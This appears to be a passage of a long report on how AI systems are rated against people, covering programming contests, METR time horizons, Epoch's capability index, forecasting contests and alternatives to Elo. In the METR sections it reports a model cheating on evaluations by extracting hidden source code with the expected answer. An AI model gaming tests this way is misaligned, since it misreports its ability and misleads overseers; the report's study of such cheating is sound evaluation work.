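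To avoid attention, the team held back the full set of submissions until people had nearly finished. The system still came first, although the delay lowered its score because points fall with time. The other two rounds were in Division 2, so the combined round is the strongest evidence. Li and colleagues report places and scores but no rating. Even an official rating would be hard to interpret, because each account appeared in only one reported round and the rating equation has no finite solution for first place.

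Other live contests support the conclusion that AI systems can outperform the best people. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 solved 11 of them, that an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions, and that no human team solved all 12. At the 2026 AtCoder finals, OpenAI's system beat every human finalist, scoring 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300, although it was stuck on two problems for hours.

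The clearest test under equal conditions was at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, the main contest for school students. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, ran their system during the event with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best contestant scored 498.27.

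After these results, any claim that models are still below top human level in such contests is out of date. The results do not provide a Codeforces rating, because these events use different problems and have different contestants.

### What standard rules can and cannot fix

Much of the disagreement between ratings comes from differences in procedure. The table compares five published methods.

| Source | Problems used | Attempts per problem | Treatment of time |
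|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | 54 contests, without Division 1 | 8 | Solved in the first minute |
| OpenAI, for o3 | 12 contests, Division 1 or combined | 10, chosen from 1,162 | Median human score |
| *LiveCodeBench Pro*, main ratings | Problems rated by difficulty | 1 | Ignored |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | 40 contests, Divisions 1 and 2 | Up to 8 | Not specified; expected penalties included |
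| *Step 3.5 Flash* | 53 problems from Division 2 | 8 | Submitted at the start |

Evaluators could remove most of these differences by agreeing on the contests, the number of attempts, the order of submissions and the treatment of time. Zheng, Dong and colleagues recommend a fixed procedure and several runs. Evaluators would also have to agree on programming languages and on which problems to leave out. Quan and colleagues found that models left to choose a language wrote Python more than 95% of the time, although all the models they tested in both languages did better in C++, which runs faster. OpenAI dropped one contest because an interactive problem was inconvenient to grade, and models have been weak on interactive problems.

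Matching contests to a model's ability would help with the ceiling. A system that can solve every Division 4 problem should be rated on harder contests, just as a grandmaster's rating should not depend mainly on games against beginners. But there may be no stronger human field for systems that now finish first in combined rounds.

If evaluators agreed on a procedure, ratings would be comparable between models. A model and a person with equal ratings could still differ in skill, because contest standings combine several abilities, including speed, into one rank. A person may reach a high rating by solving hard problems late in the contest, while a model may reach the same rating by solving easier ones immediately. Speed should count when the claim is that the model would finish about as high as the person. But points for speed are misleading as evidence that the model can solve the problems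 the person can solve, and success rates at each level of difficulty are better evidence for that.

People's results vary less across problem types than models' do, so a human rating of 2100 gives a fair idea of what someone can do on most problems. A model with the same rating could perform like a grandmaster on combinatorics and like an average contestant on interactive problems. Its rating may therefore predict how it places in contests with the usual mix of problems, but not when that mix changes.

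Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to about 1900 over a series of recent contests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by nearly 600 points. They suggest that problem setters had begun to choose problems that language models do badly on, to discourage contestants from cheating with them. They did not test this, and problem styles also change for other reasons. If they are right, problem setters lowered the models' ratings much as players lower a frozen program's rating by learning its weaknesses.

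Contestants' use of AI can also distort the human ratings. In October 2025, the Codeforces user SirOcylder complained in *AI has ruined this contest, especially for Div. 1 contestants* that one problem in a large round suited language models so well that many weaker accounts solved it and pushed honest contestants down. Codeforces later rolled the ratings back. This is one user's account, but the problem it describes would affect any rating based on standings. If some contestants submit a model's work, an evaluator who inserts another model into the standings is partly comparing it with AI instead of people.

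## Scales of ability built on human task difficulty

Codeforces ratings compare models with people who attempted the same problems. Some newer scales have no human contestants and instead rate each task by how hard it is for people. A model's score depends on which tasks it completes. The mathematics is close to Elo's, with tasks in place of opponents, and it needs similar assumptions.

### Tasks as opponents

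Item response theory is the part of testing theory that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. In its simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, someone with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If a solver's ability θ equals a question's difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is one half. Writing π for e^θ and δ for e^b turns the formula into π / (π + δ), which is the Bradley-Terry model with the question as the second player. A correct answer counts as a win for the solver, and a failure counts as a win for the question.

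Additivity now means that the gap in log-odds between two tasks is the same for every solver. Suppose people solve one task 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, so the second task is 382 Elo points harder. A model that solves the easier task half the time should solve the harder one only 10% of the time. If it instead solves the harder one 90% of the time, no choice of difficulties fits both the people and the model. The best fit then makes the two tasks equally hard and the people and the model equally able. It predicts 70% in all four cases and is wrong by 20 percentage points in each.

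Test makers often add a second number for each question, its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. This makes the model more flexible, but it still assumes that two solvers of equal ability have the same chance of success on any given question. Psychologists check that assumption by looking for differential item functioning, where two groups do differently on a question although their overall ability is equal. They can drop a few such questions from an exam, but a scale that compares people with AI has a more serious problem if many of its tasks show this difference.

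### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It is not how long the model can work alone, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains where the human times come from. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks. They average about five years' experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

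The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the AI's horizon, and β is the drop in log-odds each time the task doubles in length. This is an item response model, but METR fixes the task difficulties in advance from human times instead of estimating them from the AI's successes and failures.

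OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows how to read the curve. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. There are 2.454 doublings between 25 and 137 minutes, so β is 1.386 / 2.454 = 0.565. With t in minutes, the curve is

log-odds = 4.01 − 0.565 × log₂ t

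The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success are zero, so log₂ t = 4.01 / 0.565 = 7.10 and t = 137. The same equation gives a success rate for any other length.

| Time a human expert needs | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Each doubling of task length lowers GPT-5's chances of success as much as facing an opponent rated 98 Elo points higher would. The top row extends the curve into a range where little data supports it. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

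### What the human times leave out

METR averages completion times over successful attempts only, so a task that nine out of ten experts failed would be assigned the same length as one they all finished, if the successful attempts took equally long. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model matches experts on two-hour tasks. That comparison also requires the experts' own success rate on those tasks, which might be well above or below 50%.

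The experts also start without knowing the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and thinks its task times are probably too long for someone who does similar work every day. If such a person would need half the time on every task, all horizons should be half as long. Like a wrong offset between two rating pools, this error would not change the order of the models or the growth rate of their horizons, but it would make every comparison with experienced staff wrong.

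METR also warns that its tasks are mostly about software, are well specified, and have results that a computer can check. It found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Horizons also depend on whether a model can write out its reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them do so, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes.

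### Recent values and the effect of cheating

Horizons have grown so fast that METR has struggled to keep measuring them. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then cut this to about 12.0 after correcting a mistake in its fitting method. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The next month, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability, just as game results cannot set one for a chess program that beats everyone.

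*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents METR's newest measurements, which include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR estimated how long the new long tasks take people, so the top of the scale is probably based less on measured human performance than the bottom.

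A model can also pass a task without doing it. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR concluded that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

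The way an evaluator scores cheating can substantially change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose that in 100 runs on tasks of one length, a model succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator excludes those runs. On a curve with GPT-5's slope, the longest of the three horizons would be 2.7 times the shortest. None of the three rules is clearly correct, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Cheating also seems common on the long tasks that matter most for recent models. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

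### Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The fit gives each model one capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Epoch's index applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests. Suppose two benchmarks have the same slope, and a model scores 90% on one and 50% on the other. Its odds of success are 9 to 1 on the first and even on the second. If a newer model scores 75% on the harder benchmark, its odds there are 3 to 1, so the index predicts odds of 27 to 1, or a score of 96%, on the easier one. The prediction relies on additivity, as Elo predictions do for chess players who have never met.

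Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In July 2026, The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter on benchmarks, listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.61 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.01. These scores are unrelated to IQ, although they look like IQ scores. Both anchors are AI models, and the scale includes no human scores.

Analysts convert ECI scores into time horizons to express them in human terms. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared converted horizons with data on work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios combine two kinds of error, because the conversion extends METR's results to models that METR had not measured and the companies' tasks are messier than METR's.

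Testing models directly on real work avoids the conversion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The index may still rank the models correctly, but it doesn't mark which score is equivalent to an employee's ability, so a higher score doesn't show that a model has reached that level.

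### Does difficulty for people order difficulty for AI?

On average, tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for research tasks that its staff handed to AI agents. In October 2026 the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The rates in March were 23% and 13%, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

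Human time predicts success on single tasks much less well than it predicts these averages. METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time determined its chances, the curve would give it a 44% to 58% chance on each task, and it would get the same result in all six runs on only 3% to 5% of the tasks. It actually did so on about two thirds.

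Errors in the human times may explain part of this. But the more likely explanation is that the tasks differ in ways that greatly affect whether GPT-5 succeeds but add little to the time people need. In that case, GPT-5's 50% horizon is mostly the task length at which it can do about half the tasks, rather than the length at which it has an even chance on each task. Replacing some of the tasks it always fails with tasks it always solves would then lengthen the horizon without changing the model, much as adding copies of one player can raise another player's Elo rating.

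The forum post *How to game the METR plot* argues that developers could produce this effect by training on the right tasks. At the time, METR had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for leading models. Many were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises, which companies were already targeting for commercial reasons. Two more successes out of 14 raise the success rate by 14 percentage points. On GPT-5's curve, the difference between 50% and 64% success corresponds to a roughly twofold difference in task length, though the curve itself would shift less because it is also fitted to tasks of other lengths. METR has since added more tasks.

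OpenAI's data also show how much the kind of work matters. From August to mid-October, its agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Differences in task length alone are unlikely to explain this gap. The agents' odds of success were 37% lower on tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band than on those in the two-to-four-hour band. If the odds fell by that much with each doubling of length, the coding tasks would have to take people about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks to account for the gap.

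Most benchmarks are scored automatically, for example by running a program against tests, which favours work that can be checked this way. METR (2025) found that code which passes such checks can still be poorly formatted or of poor general quality, and concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how agents perform in practice. METR's newest suite therefore includes tasks that people must judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however. On the design task, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

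As a rough estimate, a line through OpenAI's two time bands puts the 50% point for ordinary work at about 2.2 hours, compared with about a working week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's test suite. The two figures do not measure the same thing, because OpenAI estimated human effort in its own way and counted only tasks finished without help. Still, a reader who takes the one-week horizon as a forecast for delegated research would expect far too much.

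### When people and AI answer the same questions

Forecasting contests can compare people and AI without a scale of human difficulty, because both sides predict the same events. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

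No one had to estimate how hard the questions were for people or assume they were equally hard for bots. The result supports the claim that the two teams did about equally well on those questions. That claim stays close to what Metaculus measured, unlike a claim about employees derived from a benchmark score.

Even here, AI systems do not share a single level of ability. When Metaculus combined the forecasts of all 274 bots instead of the best ten, the bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question. Among individuals, people took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. A near tie between teams can also hide large differences on particular questions. If the bots did much better on half the questions and much worse on the other half, the average difference would still be close to zero, and a contest with a different mix of questions would have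 a clear winner.

Forecasting scores also make sense only next to those of groups of people whose ability readers already know. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise. ForecastBench, another test that includes leading human forecasters, gave a similar result to the Metaculus contest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best models about level with those forecasters.

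### From Go to general ability scales

KataGo's defeats suggest a broader argument against reading ability scores as statements about people. The argument has three premises:

1. A system scores above nearly everyone on ordinary tasks.
2. A search that costs much less than training the system finds situations in which it reliably fails.
3. People with the same score would not fail in those situations.

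The score therefore does not show that the system is at least as capable as those people in every situation the scale is meant to cover. All three premises hold for Go, but the argument is less complete for language models.

Contest results establish that AI models earn high scores, at least in programming. There is also good evidence that they fail where people with the same score would not. For example, o3 failed a Codeforces problem far below its rating. GPT-5's uneven results on METR's tasks are weaker evidence of such failures, because METR's times do not show how often experts failed the same tasks.

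The premise about a low-compute search has the least support outside games. METR and Epoch use fixed sets of tasks, so their scores can't show what an attacker would find. Most attacks on KataGo used only a fraction of the computing power that had gone into training it, but almost no attacker would have the same fraction of the computing power used to train a leading language model. However, once a computer had found the ring attack, a person could use it unaided.

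Go programs may also be a special case because they learn by self-play, against opponents that share their blind spots. Language models learn from human writing and then from tasks, which exposes them to far more than their own habits and is a good reason not to expect a weakness exactly like KataGo's. But their later training concentrates on work that a computer can check, and Newsroom America describes coding and mathematics as the fields that have gained most from it. The resulting gaps are in ordinary work, such as judging an argument or designing a useful test, whereas KataGo's weakness involves large rings of stones, which are rare. Evaluators can find gaps in ordinary work by choosing a wider range of tasks, without training an adversary.

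The fact that Go programs are frozen matters less, because a language model also stays the same until its developer releases a new version, and a horizon applies only to the version that METR tested. But people who use a language model are usually trying to help it succeed. They can rephrase a request or give the model a different task, whereas KataGo's opponent repeats whatever worked last time.

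That cooperation is part of a larger objection, that tasks do not adapt to defeat the model. A training run does not change to confuse the agent monitoring it, so an average over past runs is a reasonable guide to the next one. The objection is much weaker when someone gains from the model's failure, as an intruder does when a model is guarding a computer network. Even a passive test can produce a score that is too high rather than too low, as happened when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a test by extracting a hidden answer.

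Many people who use these scales only want to forecast average usefulness, so they don't need to know the worst case. A firm that wants a practice partner for Go players can ignore KataGo's weakness. But these forecasts need the right mix of tasks. Given OpenAI's success rates, a team that splits its work evenly between monitoring and serving code should expect agents to complete 52% of it, while a team whose work is nine tenths serving code should expect the same agents to complete about 30%.

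Averages are also a poor guide when failures are very harmful. If a failure does 50 times as much harm as a success does good, delegating a task breaks even only when success is 50 times as likely as failure. GPT-5's 50% horizon was more than two hours, but its curve reaches those odds only for tasks that take a person about a minute.

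## Ways to report strength with more than one number

A single rating averages over opponents or tasks, so it hides how much a system's results vary between them. Some alternatives give each player extra numbers, while others keep one number but change how much each opponent counts towards it. Both can correct errors in how a rating summarises results, but neither provides results against opponents that nobody has tried.

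### Extra numbers for cycles

Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, gives each player i an ordinary rating r_i and at least one pair of extra numbers, a_i and b_i. With one pair, and everything measured in Elo points, the predicted lead of i over j is

lead = r_i − r_j + (a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j)

The usual Elo formula converts this lead into an expected score. The part in brackets changes sign when i and j swap places, so it adds to one player's lead exactly what it subtracts from the other's. Unlike a difference between two ratings, the bracketed part can favour A over B, B over C and C over A all at once.

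In the circle where each player beats the next 75% of the time, every favourite should have a lead of 191 points. These numbers produce it:

| Player | r | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 191 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | −191 | −1 |

For A against B, the bracket is 191 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 191. For B against C, it is 0 × (−1) − 1 × (−191) = 191, and for C against A it is (−191) × 0 − (−1) × 191 = 191. The model now predicts 75% in all three pairings, where Elo predicted 50%.

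Using nine numbers to describe three results saves nothing, so the method is useful only if a few numbers per player can describe many pairings. For the eight Go programs that included the AlphaGo cycle, it reduced the error in predicted win rates (the square root of the summed squared errors) from 0.85 to 0.35. But that fit used 24 numbers for 28 pairings, and Balduzzi and colleagues seem to have checked it on the same results they fitted, so the smaller error is weak evidence that the method would predict new pairings.

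*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a variant that may be easier to read. This variant sorts players into categories and adds a table of how strongly each category counters the others. With three or nine categories, it was slightly more accurate than a neural network that learned a similar table.

### Strength and consistency

The disc rating of Bertrand and colleagues uses two numbers per player, a strength s and a consistency v:

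probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(−v_i × v_j × (s_i − s_j)))

If every player's consistency is positive, the stronger player is always the favourite. A player with high consistency reliably beats weaker players and reliably loses to stronger ones. If every player's consistency is 1, the formula reduces to Elo.

This corrects the case in which Elo ranked the best player second. The first player won 55% of its games against each of the other two, and the second won 95% of its games against the third. The following values reproduce all three win rates.

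| Player | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.083 |
| Second | 1 | 2.43 |
| Third | 0 | 1.21 |

The order is now right, and the first player's low consistency explains its narrow wins. However, a reader cannot tell from the strengths alone how far apart two players are, because strengths of 4, 3 and 0, with consistencies of 0.101, 1.98 and 0.495, give exactly the same predictions.

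The formula can describe a cycle only if some player has a negative consistency, and then the strengths no longer rank the players. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, one pair of numbers per player can describe only a fully transitive set of players or a cycle through all of them. Results that mix the two need several pairs per player, and at most one of those pairs can be transitive.

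To test the method, they hid 20% of the pairings and predicted them from the rest. Averaged over the games that Czarnecki and colleagues had studied, disc ratings predicted the hidden results better than multidimensional Elo while using fewer numbers. The gain over plain Elo depended on how cyclic the results were. In simulated results that were three quarters cyclic, one pair of numbers cut the mean squared error from 0.063 to 0.012. In results that were one quarter cyclic, the error fell only from 0.0100 to 0.0098. In games with purely random results, the extra numbers made predictions worse by fitting noise.

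### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' other proposal, Nash averaging, keeps one rating per player but reweights the opponents. The weights come from a game in which two people each pick a player from the pool without seeing the other's pick, and each scores their player's lead over the other's. They may pick at random with fixed probabilities. At equilibrium, neither person can raise their average score by changing only their own probabilities. A player's Nash rating is its average lead over an opponent drawn with the equilibrium probabilities. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.

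In the circle, A, B and C each get a probability of one third. If a second copy of C joins, the two copies split C's third, so each gets one sixth. A leads B by 191 points and trails each copy of C by 191, so A's rating is still 191/3 − 191/6 − 191/6 = 0.

| Copies of C | Weights of A and B | Weight of each copy of C | Nash ratings of A, B and C | Elo ratings of A and B, with C at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
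| 1 | 1/3 each | 1/3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 each | 1/6 | 0, 0, 0 | −44, +44 |
| 10 | 1/3 each | 1/30 | 0, 0, 0 | −140, +140 |

Copies therefore no longer matter, but genuinely different players still do. The estimates for KataGo show how much. They put the adversary 620 points above KataGo in direct play, KataGo 655 above the best human, and the best human 3,079 above both the adversary and a 17-kyu person. The Nash ratings then depend on who is in the pool:

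| Pool | Adversary | KataGo | Best human | 17-kyu person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo and both people | – | 0 | −655 | −3,734 |
| The same, with the adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3,079 |
| Adversary, KataGo and the 17-kyu person | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The highest possible Nash rating is zero. Adding the adversary to the pool removes KataGo's lead over the best human, which fairly reflects KataGo's weakness against the adversary. But if the best human is then removed from the pool, a novice ties with KataGo.

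Small changes in the data can also shift the equilibrium, and so the ratings, abruptly. In the last row, the novice wins exactly half of their games against the adversary. If the novice won 49% instead, the equilibrium would put all its weight on the adversary, KataGo's rating would fall to −620, and the novice's would be −7. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, and also warn that the method takes an adversarial view and gives users no control over the weights.

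Balduzzi and colleagues applied a version of Nash averaging to 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games. In this version, one side chooses an agent and the other chooses the game to test it on. The human tied for first place with the best programs. The researchers concluded that programs had looked better than people partly because the collection contained many games that suited programs. This is a useful criticism of the average score, but the tie is weak evidence that the human and the programs are equally strong, since every agent with a positive weight at equilibrium gets the same rating.

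The same problem of repeated tests affects language models, because users of a chatbot leaderboard may submit many similar prompts. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, extended the equilibrium approach to a game with three players, one choosing a prompt and two choosing models. They compared 17 models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply with 250 added prompts, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that earlier extensions of Nash averaging to more than two players did not guarantee this protection against copies.

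The judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment was Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, so they warn against treating the ranking as objective. The method also needs a complete table of results. Their experiment used about 544,000 judgments, eight for each prompt and pair of models. Ignoring repetition is also not always right. If thousands of people ask for help with the same kind of spreadsheet, a buyer may want that task to count thousands of times.

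### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (2019) replaces the equilibrium with a model of evolution. In this model, everyone in a population uses the same player. Occasionally someone tries another, and if it beats the current one, it tends to take over. The method ranks players by the share of time the population spends on each. In the circle, every player gets a third of the time. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for games research, says that α-Rank remains practical to compute in general games where Nash equilibria are not.

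However, it does not remove the effect of copies. If better players almost always take over, adding a second copy of C cuts A's share from a third to a fifth, because two players can now displace A. B gets two fifths, and the two copies of C get two fifths between them.

Some researchers publish α-Rank alongside other ratings. Bailey (2025), in *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, compared language-model agents that could revise their own instructions with agents that could not. The self-revising agents ranked higher on Elo, on a version of Bradley-Terry that handles draws, and on α-Rank. This agreement makes it less likely that the choice of formula produced the result. A biased judge could still have skewed it, because all three methods used the same judged comparisons.

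### Which method finds the right order fastest?

In January 2026, Lanctot and colleagues compared 17 evaluation algorithms. In each round, an algorithm received the scores of two agents on one task and updated its ranking. Some algorithms could influence which agents or tasks came next. The simulated tests had eight agents, 50 tasks and a known true ranking. The Atari test used published scores for eight agents, one of them a human expert, on 57 games.

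The table gives the average error in finding and ordering the top three agents over 10,000 rounds, where 0 is perfect. Soft Condorcet Optimization looks for ratings whose order disagrees with as few of the observed comparisons as possible.

| Method | Simulated, similar tasks | Simulated, varied tasks | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
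| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

Elo was never the best of these four methods, but it always came close. Nash averaging did badly because it concentrated its weight on the tasks where agents scored lowest, and the agents' ranking on those tasks could be very different from their ranking on the rest. When the tasks were varied, an algorithm that picked a representative subset of them had the lowest error, 0.037.

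This test measures how well a method recovers one overall order, so it penalises methods designed to check whether such an order is meaningful. The Atari result also somewhat favours Soft Condorcet Optimization. Atari has no true ranking, so Lanctot and colleagues instead used the order that disagreed least with the rankings on individual games, which is close to the order that method is designed to find.

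### Scheduling and skill profiles

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that keeps a single rating but adds other information. The system runs Game Arena, a platform where language models play each other. The results cover 39 models and 147,015 matches across ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a word game for teams.

A scheduler assigns more matches to the pairs that need them. For each game, it fits a Bradley-Terry model and estimates the confidence that one AI model in a pair is stronger than the other. A pair gets its full allowance of matches up to 95% confidence and fewer above that. For example, a pair with a target of 100 matches gets 78 at 98% confidence and 48 at 99%. In the eight two-player games, this took 61.9% fewer matches than giving every scheduled pair its full allowance. When Plomecka and colleagues replayed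 the scheduler on a complete chess tournament of 18 models, it used 1,462 of the 6,120 games and reproduced the full ranking almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.9965.

For ranking ordinary models, this is a large saving: the whole evaluation cost about $1.4 million instead of the $3.8 million that full allowances would have cost. But the scheduler saves most on pairs with wide rating gaps. Pairs within 40 points of each other used 96% of their allowance, and pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%. If a model lost to nearly everyone but beat the leader, the scheduler could stop requesting matches between the two after only a few, because the model's low rating would imply that the leader was stronger.

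The unified leaderboard then combines the games, giving each the same total weight. In the November results, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 424 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 361. The zero point comes from other models, so these scores don't show how the models compare with human players.

Skill profiles show differences between models that a combined rating doesn't. Fifteen AI researchers rated how much each game they knew requires planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, social reasoning and language. The system uses these ratings to weight each model's results. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal combined ratings, 247 and 243. Opus 5 scored higher on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, while Sol scored higher on the other three skills and won their poker match-up 118 to 82.

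Someone choosing a model for negotiation would learn more from the profile than from the four-point gap. But the profile depends on the researchers' opinions about the games, and some games had only three raters. The published scores also run from 0 for the weakest model in the pool to 1 for the strongest, so adding a new model can change the other models' profiles.

### What to publish beside a rating

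The simplest addition is a full table of results for every pairing. *VGC-Bench* (2025) prints one for agents that play competitive Pokémon. In matches of 100 games, an agent trained by fictitious play (against a mixture of earlier opponents) beat a self-play agent 70–30. The self-play agent beat one trained by a method called double oracle 95–5, and the double-oracle agent beat the fictitious-play agent 62–38. Elo ratings calculated from the average log-odds of these three agents alone would put the self-play agent 101 points above the fictitious-play agent, even though it lost their match. The table shows this cycle without any formula. However, it requires many more matches as players are added, since ten players have 45 pairings and 100 players have 4,950.

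Evaluators can also test whether ratings predict results that were not used to calculate them. Bertrand and colleagues hid random pairings, which checks additivity among players already rated. For a harder test, evaluators can leave out a whole group of opponents, such as every program from another developer, then rate them from a few games and check whether the ratings predict the remaining results.

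Neither practice looks for new weaknesses. To find them, an evaluator has to train an exploiter against the system. The exploiter's win rate means little on its own, so the evaluator should also publish the rating of the version tested, how much that version searched, how much computing power the exploiter needed, what access it had to the system, and which attacks failed. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, covers both the Elo ratings and the non-exploitability of agents trained for a video game, so one report can include both.

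Regular games against people would keep the link to the human scale up to date. Organisers should separately report the results of people who had studied the program.

These practices differ in whether they would have exposed KataGo's weakness before anyone knew about it.

| Practice | Before the adversary existed | With the adversary in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Multidimensional Elo or disc ratings | No | Yes, as a cycle |
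| Nash averaging or α-Rank | No | Yes, but the ranking depends on who else is included |
| Full table of pairings | No | Yes |
| Skill profile | No | Only if it separates results by opponent |
| Prediction test | No | Yes, if the test includes games between the adversary and KataGo |
| Games with people | Very unlikely | Only if the people know the attack |
| Trained exploiter | Yes, with enough computing power | Already done |

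The "yes" for the trained exploiter needs a qualification because the first adversary found only the early pass. An evaluator who stopped there would have missed the more serious weakness.

### When plain Elo is enough

Plain Elo works well for most comparisons in AI development, which are between similar systems, such as this week's version of a program and last week's. If the two versions play each other directly, the rating gap is just their score converted to the Elo scale, so it requires no assumption about additivity. When the versions are close in strength, a thousand games without draws give a standard error of about 11 points, and developers can repeat the test overnight.

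When two systems play the same opponents, errors in the rating model often affect both similarly and partly cancel. If the results are only mildly cyclic, extra numbers would hardly improve the predictions, and Elo's single number is easier to read.

Developers run into problems when they use the rating as their only target. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, developers who kept adding whichever model had the highest Elo rating produced models specialised in the skills that the prompts over-represented. A developer choosing by Elo alone would also have rejected the version of KataGo hardened over nine rounds.
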